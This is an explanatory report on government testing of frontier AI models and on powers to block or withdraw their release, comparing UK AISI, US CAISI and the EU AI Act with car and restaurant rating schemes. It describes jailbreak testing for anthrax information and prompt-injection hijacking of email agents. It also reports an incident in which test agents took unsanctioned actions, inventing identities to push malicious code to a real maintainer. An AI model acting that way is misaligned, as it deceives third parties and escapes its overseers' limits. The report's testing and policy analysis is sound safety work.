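# Government testing of AI models and government power to block their release

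## The difference between testing a model and controlling its release

An AI model gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and even its developer often cannot predict what it will be able to do. Several governments have therefore set up offices to test the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of these offices can only report what they find, while other public bodies can stop a company from releasing a model or make it withdraw one that people already use.

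Testing a model and controlling its release may involve the same test, with the same questions and scoring. They differ in who decides what happens to the model afterward and in what happens if the government does nothing.

In advisory testing, a public body tests a model and reports its findings but cannot stop the developer from releasing it. The developer does not have to wait for government approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works this way. The trade association techUK (2024) described the institute's evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as certifications that a system is "safe" or "unsafe", and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. UK AISI has written that the science is "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

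Under prior approval, the government decides whether a model can be released, and the developer may not release it until the government agrees. Licensing is one form of prior approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approach "approval regulation" and bases it on the American agencies that approve aircraft designs, medicines and nuclear plants.

A withdrawal order restricts or removes a model that is already available. As with prior approval, the government decides, but the model stays available unless the government acts. Prior approval and withdrawal orders are both blocking powers, meaning legal authority to forbid, suspend, restrict or reverse the release or use of a model.

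Cars and medicines show the two ends of the range between testing a product and controlling its release. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of up to five stars. The ratings are meant to help buyers choose better and encourage manufacturers to make cars safer than the legal minimum, but a car that meets the minimum can still go on sale with a poor rating. For medicines, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect.

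A government can also have the power to block an activity but allow it to proceed if officials don't respond. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a human trial can begin thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration receives the application, unless the agency imposes a hold. The same drug can't be sold until the agency approves it. A rule that promises only "government review" therefore omits what matters most to a company with a launch date, which is whether it can proceed if the government hasn't responded.

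### From advice to prohibition

A government can have several powers that go further than publishing a report but stop short of a ban, and it can have some without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, scores the capacity to test separately from the capacity to control deployment. The control score covers approval or filing rules, legally required safety measures, and arrangements for suspension or withdrawal.

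The mildest step is to publish the findings so that customers, rivals and journalists can act on them. This requires no power over the developer, although testers do need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model. Next, the government can ask for changes. A letter asking one company for a stronger filter makes clear who is expected to respond, which a paragraph about cyber risk in a public report does not. The company can still lawfully refuse.

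Compelling access is the first step that requires a legal duty. Developers can then no longer avoid a bad result by declining the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary American review programme would miss models if major developers stayed out. The European Union's AI Act partly compels access. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the power to request documentation and information from providers of general-purpose models. A government that can only compel access may know everything about a model and still have no control over its release.

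A government that can set conditions on a release can let it go ahead in a modified form, perhaps with extra safeguards or for vetted customers only. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which an unsatisfied regulator could demand more tests, more protections around the model, or further training. Officials are then making judgments about the product that its engineers used to make.

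Suspension goes further because it cuts off access to the model altogether, either for a fixed time or until the developer fixes something. It also shifts the cost of delay to the company, which keeps earning while a request is pending but not while a suspension is in force. The company then becomes the one that wants a quick resolution. A prohibition has no end date, so the developer has to get the decision reversed, whereas under a suspension it could wait or comply.

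Many of the stronger powers are in one provision of the AI Act, *Article 93*. It lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which again means asking the company to act, but with the stronger measures clearly available.

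A prior approval rule blocks the release of every model it covers until the government approves that model. If the government instead relies on withdrawal orders, developers can release models without approval, and each order removes one specific model.

### Deployment, publication and internal use

"Release" can mean either deployment or publication. A company deploys a model by letting people send it requests while keeping the model on its own servers. It publishes a model by putting the weights, which are the numbers set during training, on the internet for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that no outsider can access, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to downloadable weights such as those of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's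 R1.

A company can withdraw a hosted model because every use of it passes through machines the company controls. The company can close the service, shut out some customers or change a filter, and the change reaches everyone at once. American users of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access this way in June 2026. After that shutdown, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned American developers that the government could suspend their flagship products "with little warning".

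Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot switch it off, because downloaded copies run on other people's computers without contacting the developer. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. Microsoft wanted to withdraw the model and had the legal right to delete it, but could not remove those copies. A government order to withdraw it would have faced the same problem.

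Takedowns are not useless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from the big hosting sites as a real barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. But publication weakens the middle of the ladder as well as the top, since users can retrain a downloaded model until its safeguards are gone, and a condition that the developer keep a filter in place then binds nobody who matters. Whatever a government wants to do about published weights it mostly has to do beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly gives priority to testing for the worst case, including deliberate retraining for harm, before the weights go out. (Hosting is no guarantee either: a thief who copies the weights from a company's servers puts them beyond recall too.)

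Companies also use models internally, for their own work, without offering them to anyone else. For months before the public hears of its best model, a developer may use it to write code and help build the next one. A power to block release does not cover this use, and an order removing a model from public sale does not necessarily cover it either. Proposals on internal use still focus on giving authorities information about it. The Singapore document calls for ways to make outside authorities aware of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

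### One model under three authorities

Suppose a company called Alder plans to launch a hosted model, Wren, on 1 June. Government testers ask forty volunteers with basic computer training to break into a copy of a water company's network. Within a week, eleven of the twenty volunteers who have Wren get in, compared with one of the twenty who work without it. Wren therefore gives real help with a cyberattack, and the result is the same whichever kind of body runs the test.

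| | Advisory body | Prior-approval body | Body with withdrawal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10 to 24 May, by agreement with Alder | 10 to 24 May, after Alder applies | 3 to 15 June, on the public version |
| Who learns the result | Alder on 24 May; the public later, perhaps in summary | The agency and Alder on 24 May; the public when the agency rules | The agency on 15 June, then Alder; the public when the service stops |
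| Who decides | Alder | The agency | Alder first, the agency afterwards |
| When the public has Wren | From 1 June, or a later date of Alder's choosing | From 20 July, with conditions | From 1 June to 18 June |
| If the body does nothing | Wren launches on 1 June | Wren stays unreleased | Wren stays available |

Under the advisory body, Alder decides what to do next, and the testers have done their job whatever it chooses. Alder may train Wren to refuse such requests, offer it first to firms that defend networks, or launch on schedule because a rival is launching the same week.

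The prior-approval body keeps Wren away from attackers until Alder has added safeguards. It also keeps Wren from the water company for seven weeks, when the company's staff could have used it to find the vulnerability before attackers did. Alder would face the same delay if Wren were harmless and the agency were short of staff.

An agency with withdrawal powers acts after people have been using the model for seventeen days. Honest customers lose the tool overnight, while anyone who has used it to break into a network keeps what they took. If Alder had published the weights on 1 June, the 18 June order would have removed little more than a download page. The prior-approval body's position would not have changed, because the weights would still have been on Alder's servers.

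### One agency in two roles

A single agency can hold more than one of these roles. NHTSA, which issues the star ratings, does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency then buys new cars from dealers and has contractors test them against the legal standards. An apparent failure starts an investigation in which the manufacturer can examine the car and question the laboratory. If the case continues to a final decision, a public hearing comes first. *Conformity Assessment Program* (Harris 2012), a presentation by the director of NHTSA's compliance office, confirms that the agency may order a recall. NHTSA therefore combines advisory ratings with a power close to a withdrawal order.

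AI has similar arrangements. The AI Office evaluates models, with outside experts if it wishes, according to an explanatory passage of the AI Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The same law allows measures up to withdrawal and recall. In the United States, the Commerce Department has both roles. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* lists five major developers that had agreed to let the department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. The department also issued the export controls that took Fable 5 offline.

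"Voluntary" testing means only that developers have no legal duty to take part; they may still be under pressure to do so. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework on 2 June 2026 under which developers could give the government up to thirty days' early access to certain models. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it does not say what happens after the thirty days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* immediately pointed out this omission. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records OpenAI's statement that such a process should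 not become the "long-term default".

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, reads the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration and is inferring motive from timing, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the programme a de facto preapproval regime. Fear may not be the only reason companies cooperate. Just Security argues that a close partnership with the White House also helps leading firms protect their position against smaller rivals. Either way, what happened differed from the text of the order. The text left the decision to OpenAI, which could launch if it heard nothing from Washington, but the company held back the general launch. On 8 July the administration gave it "the green light", according to an Axios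 report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

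## How advisory testing bodies work

The two best-known advisory testers are AISI in London and CAISI in Washington. AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025, and had become CAISSI by November 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

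Companies test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for governments to test them too: developers' safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can test for national security risks, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

Like AISI, CAISI is not a regulator. Its official job description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes work based on voluntary agreements and standards. It also gives the centre a task that is unusual for a safety tester, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

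### What the developer hands over

Testing of an unreleased model begins with an agreement, and AISI has voluntary ones with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the section describing these new agreements from its website the same month without explanation.

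*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, sets out what AISI needs from a company. The most important item is a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for the public. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it for someone who gets past the refusals. AISI also wants to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further itself. It asks for regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best and for the company's internal test results, so that it can check its own results against them.

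AISI also protects its own secrets. It asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, since a developer that had seen the questions could prepare its model for them. Within AISI, each company and each pre-release test has a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the material.

A testing body does not need the developer's agreement to test a model whose weights are public. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it ran them from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The government can test published models whenever it likes, but usually only after everyone else has them.

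### Cyber, biological and safeguard tests

Developers often plan to launch soon after they grant access, so AISI writes its methods, and even draft reports with gaps for the results, before the model arrives. It then tests in tiers, moving up a tier if the less intensive tests find something worrying. The *Early lessons* paper described this scheme as an ideal the institute was still working toward.

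| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-built attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with trials on human volunteers | Several weeks |

For cyber risk, the basic exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can mark the result, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines that the model must work its way through one break-in at a time.

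Biological risks are harder to test, because nobody can safely let people try to make a weapon with a model's help. Instead, AISI asks the model open-ended questions and has a second model mark the answers against an expert's marking scheme, after checking that the second model's marks agree with those of human experts. It can also run an uplift study, which compares volunteers with and without the model, as in the Wren example, but on a harmless related task. These studies come closest to measuring how much the model adds to what a person could already do, but they are slow and expensive, and AISI does not run one for every danger.

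Safeguard tests measure whether users can get the public version of the model to provide the information that the helpful-only version would. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times account reprinted in The Star, describes a test that the reporter watched in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. That February, AISI had announced an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's defences on many different requests. Safeguard tests are probably the most immediately useful thing AISI offers a developer, because a company can fix such weaknesses before launch.

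### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of what it could do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a government measurement to compare with the company's own description.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person twenty hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a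 model reads and writes). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment.

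Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly one in ten to six in ten. A month later AISI tested a newer version, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported six successes in ten on "The Last Ones" and three in ten on "Cooling Tower". The rise from three to six could be luck. Finishing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, since no model had done it before. AISI also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated AI cyber ability was doubling every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then well exceeded the faster estimate.

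The evaluation ended by advising organisations, most of which would never have access to the model, to install security updates, control who can log in and keep proper logs. That is sensible for an advisory body like AISI, which cannot keep a model away from attackers but can warn hospitals and councils that attacks will soon take fewer resources.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI wrote its DeepSeek report largely for people deciding whether to use the models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

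The security results were the most useful to a customer, such as a firm that wants AI to read its customers' email. CAISI set the models up as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make plainly malicious requests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

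Other findings compared the models as products. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

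Lutnick's department promotes American technology, and the president's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in particular. Both are reasons to look closely at which models and tasks CAISI chose to compare, but they don't make the hijacking result wrong. CAISI was more careful about its choice of comparisons in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4. According to NIST, the testers first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in their set-up, then showed the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report next to others it had left out.

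### What happens to the findings

When a testing body evaluates an unreleased model, it reports its findings first to the developer, ideally before launch. It may also tell ministers and security officials, and it decides what to publish. AISI publishes selectively because a full account of how to get a model to help with anthrax would be dangerous. In 2024 it was still working out how much to share, even with the developer, when a finding touched on national security.

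A developer may ignore all of an advisory testing body's advice. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* acknowledges this, even though it is an admiring account that credits AISI with evaluating more than thirty frontier models.

Companies seem to act on some of the testers' findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's close relations with companies have helped to fix problems. AISI has also written about continuing work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the government's own accounts of its success, and they are too general for a reader to compare how a particular model behaved before and after a fix.

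There is even less evidence that the two evaluations above had an effect. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its report, so the report could not have caused the restriction, though AISI may have told the company something privately beforehand. The clearest change was at AISI, which decided that undefended ranges would soon be too easy and planned new ones with active monitoring. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. No public evidence shows that CAISI's evaluation led DeepSeek to change a model or led many customers to change their minds.

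Customers can also read too much into a test, since a model that does well in a test on anthrax can still handle insurance claims badly. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* warns purchasing departments that AISI's remit is narrow and that they still have to check how a service behaves when they use it.

### What consent buys and what it costs

A testing body without legal powers depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that no other country except the United States had this. Consent also improves the quality of the access. A law could probably force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to force engineers to mention odd behaviour they had noticed.

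Testing bodies also examine some models without the developer's consent. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, including its weights, on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published its results on 17 July, a month after anyone could download the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out sooner, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the date by which the company had planned to publish the weights. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. On the 32-step range that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

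Because testing requires the developer's consent, the developer sets the terms. It can refuse, or it can agree but hand over the model only ten days before launch. That leaves time for the light tier and perhaps some of the standard one, but not for a trial with volunteers. To get round this, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it does not yet know how similar the two would have to be. An institute also has a reason to be tactful about a company's current model if it needs access to the next one, though there is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for that reason.

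AISI depends on American politics as well as American companies. In July 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). In September, a request that US agencies test models before AISI led to a dispute over the order of testing. AISI could still test second, but if launch dates stayed the same, the time US agencies took would shorten its already short testing window.

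### The halt to CAISI's publications

In early June 2026, about a week after the executive order that set up voluntary pre-release review, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI already did.

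Objections came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June about the reported halt (Budd, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) argued that publication helps American competitiveness, whereas the usual argument is about safety. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

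The centre kept publishing some work after the June instruction. NIST's public list of the centre's work includes reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and a later one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The centre also continued to publish technical guidance, including a draft on how to run uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. Either officials relaxed the instruction or it never covered foreign models. Assessments of American models are missing, and the last entry on the list that plainly concerns an American model before its release is a joint test with AISI from late 2024.

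CAISI therefore still informs users about some models but not others. A company considering GLM-5.2 can learn from NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's general ability was close to that of an OpenAI model from the previous December, that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' did, and that it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models with public weights. A company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic gets no such comparison from CAISI and would do better to read AISI's evaluations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, published in 2026. Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had reportedly dropped its findings on content manipulation, the subject on which it had criticised DeepSeek a year before.

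Most of the pressure an advisory testing body can apply comes from publishing its results. If it stops publishing, it can still be useful to the government and the developer, who get the results privately. But customers can no longer use its advice to avoid risky models, and a developer that ignores a warning no longer has to explain itself publicly.

In November questions arose about whom the centre works for. The same AP report, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views are predictions, but the centre is badly placed to resist pressure. In April the White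 House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and since then the head of NIST has been doing the job on top of his own.

### The British argument over legal powers

In a report published on 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, complained that nobody is required to act on the risks Britain's AISI finds. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the report. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but criticised its reliance on companies' cooperation and its distance from any regulator. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions on their release and step in when harm appeared. In an earlier study, covered in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace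 Institute*, the institute's researchers concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a product is safe.

AISI itself need not become that regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it took on regulatory duties. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. In principle, a separate regulator would let AISI go on testing as before. But if AISI passes its results to a body that can delay a launch, companies may become as guarded with AISI as they would be with the regulator. If AISI keeps the results to itself, the regulator has to repeat the tests or do without them. A power to compel access would stop companies from refusing it, but would not make them as open with AISI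 as they were before.

The argument became more urgent when AISI's own cyber tests went wrong between 25 and 28 July. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of the safety filters to see the most the models could do. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins during cyber tests of their models.

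These incidents strengthen the case for taking the models seriously more than the case for compulsory testing. The agents escaped during tests, so a law requiring more tests would create more occasions for the same accident unless the testers also tightened their own security. AISI described such security changes on 1 October, along with work it still had to do.

Narayan defended the voluntary system on 3 August. He told Reuters that he cared about protecting the public and not about "obsessing only with the mechanism", and that the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed and it seemed likely to help. He had told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and pointed out that AISI already saw the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This is a fair answer to the charge that AISI can't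 get access to models, but it doesn't address the Ada Lovelace Institute's other complaint, about what happens after AISI finds a problem.

A testing law would also have to specify what the developer must submit. The July incidents involved agents with tools and an internet connection, so a test of the model alone might have missed the behaviour. Narayan did not tell Reuters what would persuade him that voluntary testing had stopped working. The clearest sign would be a developer refusing to hand over a model, but under a voluntary system neither side has to disclose a refusal.

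## When information is enough to protect people

A published test result protects people only if someone reads it and acts differently. For most products, that person is a customer. Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to answer its email and reads CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than agents built on American models. The firm must understand the finding and either switch to another model it can use or at least keep the agent away from its bank details. If enough firms switch, DeepSeek loses business and has a reason to fix the weakness, which also helps customers who never saw the report.

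Information can sometimes protect people without officials ordering anything or anyone losing a model they want. When it works, it is probably the least burdensome protection a government can offer. But every step is harder for AI models than for restaurants or cars.

### From a finding to a safer model

Customers first have to see the finding and understand it. CAISI's findings on American models no longer reach the public. AISI does publish, but a hospital's purchasing office can learn almost nothing from a success rate on capture-the-flag tasks. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a report may describe a version that customers can no longer buy.

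People's response to a finding also depends on where and how it is presented. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting the city's hygiene scores there cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. A plain warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. A government report on an AI model, by contrast, appears on a government website rather than on the page where customers sign up.

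Many people who depend on a model did not choose it. Employees use whatever their employer has bought, and a small firm's accounting software may run on a model whose name appears nowhere in the product. Even customers who can choose gain little from comparing models if every leading model has the same weakness.

Customers who can switch may not want to. Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant grades, warned in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grades would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care. Businesses choosing an AI model also weigh its price and ability against its safety. Criminals can even use a safety report to choose a model with weak safeguards to download.

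Finally, losing users has to hurt the developer. A company that gives away its model's weights earns nothing directly from a download, so it loses little when a cautious user goes elsewhere. Even a developer that does respond may fix only the dangers the test measures, as carmakers have done.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure can work from beginning to end comes from Los Angeles County. Inspectors there had scored restaurant kitchens for years but told diners little about the scores. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998, every restaurant received a card after its inspection showing an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let owners choose for a time.

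Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspection records of 13,544 restaurants to confidential sales-tax data. Before restaurants displayed grade cards, their revenue did not change with their hygiene scores. Once they had to display them, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or about $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, and by 0.7% at those with a B. It fell by about 1% at those with a C. Adjusted for changes in the marking scheme, hygiene scores rose by 5.3%. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

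The last of these results matters most for public safety, and it has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected hospital records from 1983 onward and reports of illness from 1990 onward. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, which investigators had traced mainly to one egg ranch, had struck Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it also fell in neighbouring counties. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate dropped by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced cards in 1998, it produced much the same "effect".

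In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference was clear only against central and Northern California and was insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the egg outbreak is the better explanation, because it is hard to see why the cards would have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles, which had them.

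Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. The revenue finding still shows that diners noticed the cards and acted on them. The rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that kitchens really were cleaner. Inspectors might instead have marked more generously once a low grade could drive customers away. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found faults in how local governments designed and ran their grading schemes.

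Results for other services are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, though the effect was minimal. They also cite a study of heart surgery in which report cards did net harm because they changed which patients hospitals treated.

### Crash tests and what carmakers did about them

Car ratings provide stronger evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers, crashes cars and gives the best performers a "Top Safety Pick" award. Safer cars may sell well for other reasons, so a simple comparison of sales would prove little. But the institute changes the award's criteria most years, so a car with the same crash results can win in one year and miss out in another. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) used these changes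 and Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019 to estimate that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. Some of that increase came from dealers and manufacturers advertising the award, which is one of the ways a rating reaches buyers.

Carmakers responded to the tests as well. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), thirteen manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. The institute then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, a side it had not tested before. Only one would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one, and the barrier pushed 13 inches further into its cabin than in the driver-side test.

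The institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side, so this was not exactly cheating. But it shows that improvements can be limited to what is tested. An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the dangerous questions it expects evaluators to ask, and the model might still answer similar ones. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side test in 2017, and AI testers would presumably have to keep changing their tests too.

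The ratings' effect on deaths is harder to establish, but the evidence is better than it is for restaurants. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) compares death rates in vehicles with good ratings and vehicles with worse ones. It estimates that 48,352 more people would have died between 1999 and 2024 if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. The researchers work for the institute, and they did not adjust for drivers' ages or the weight of the vehicles. They tried to separate the effect of the ratings from that of federal rules by leaving out vehicles without certain airbags and stability controls. Most of their results were close to those of earlier studies that made fuller adjustments. The exact number is somewhat doubtful, but the ratings seem likely to have saved lives.

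### Whether AI customers use evaluations

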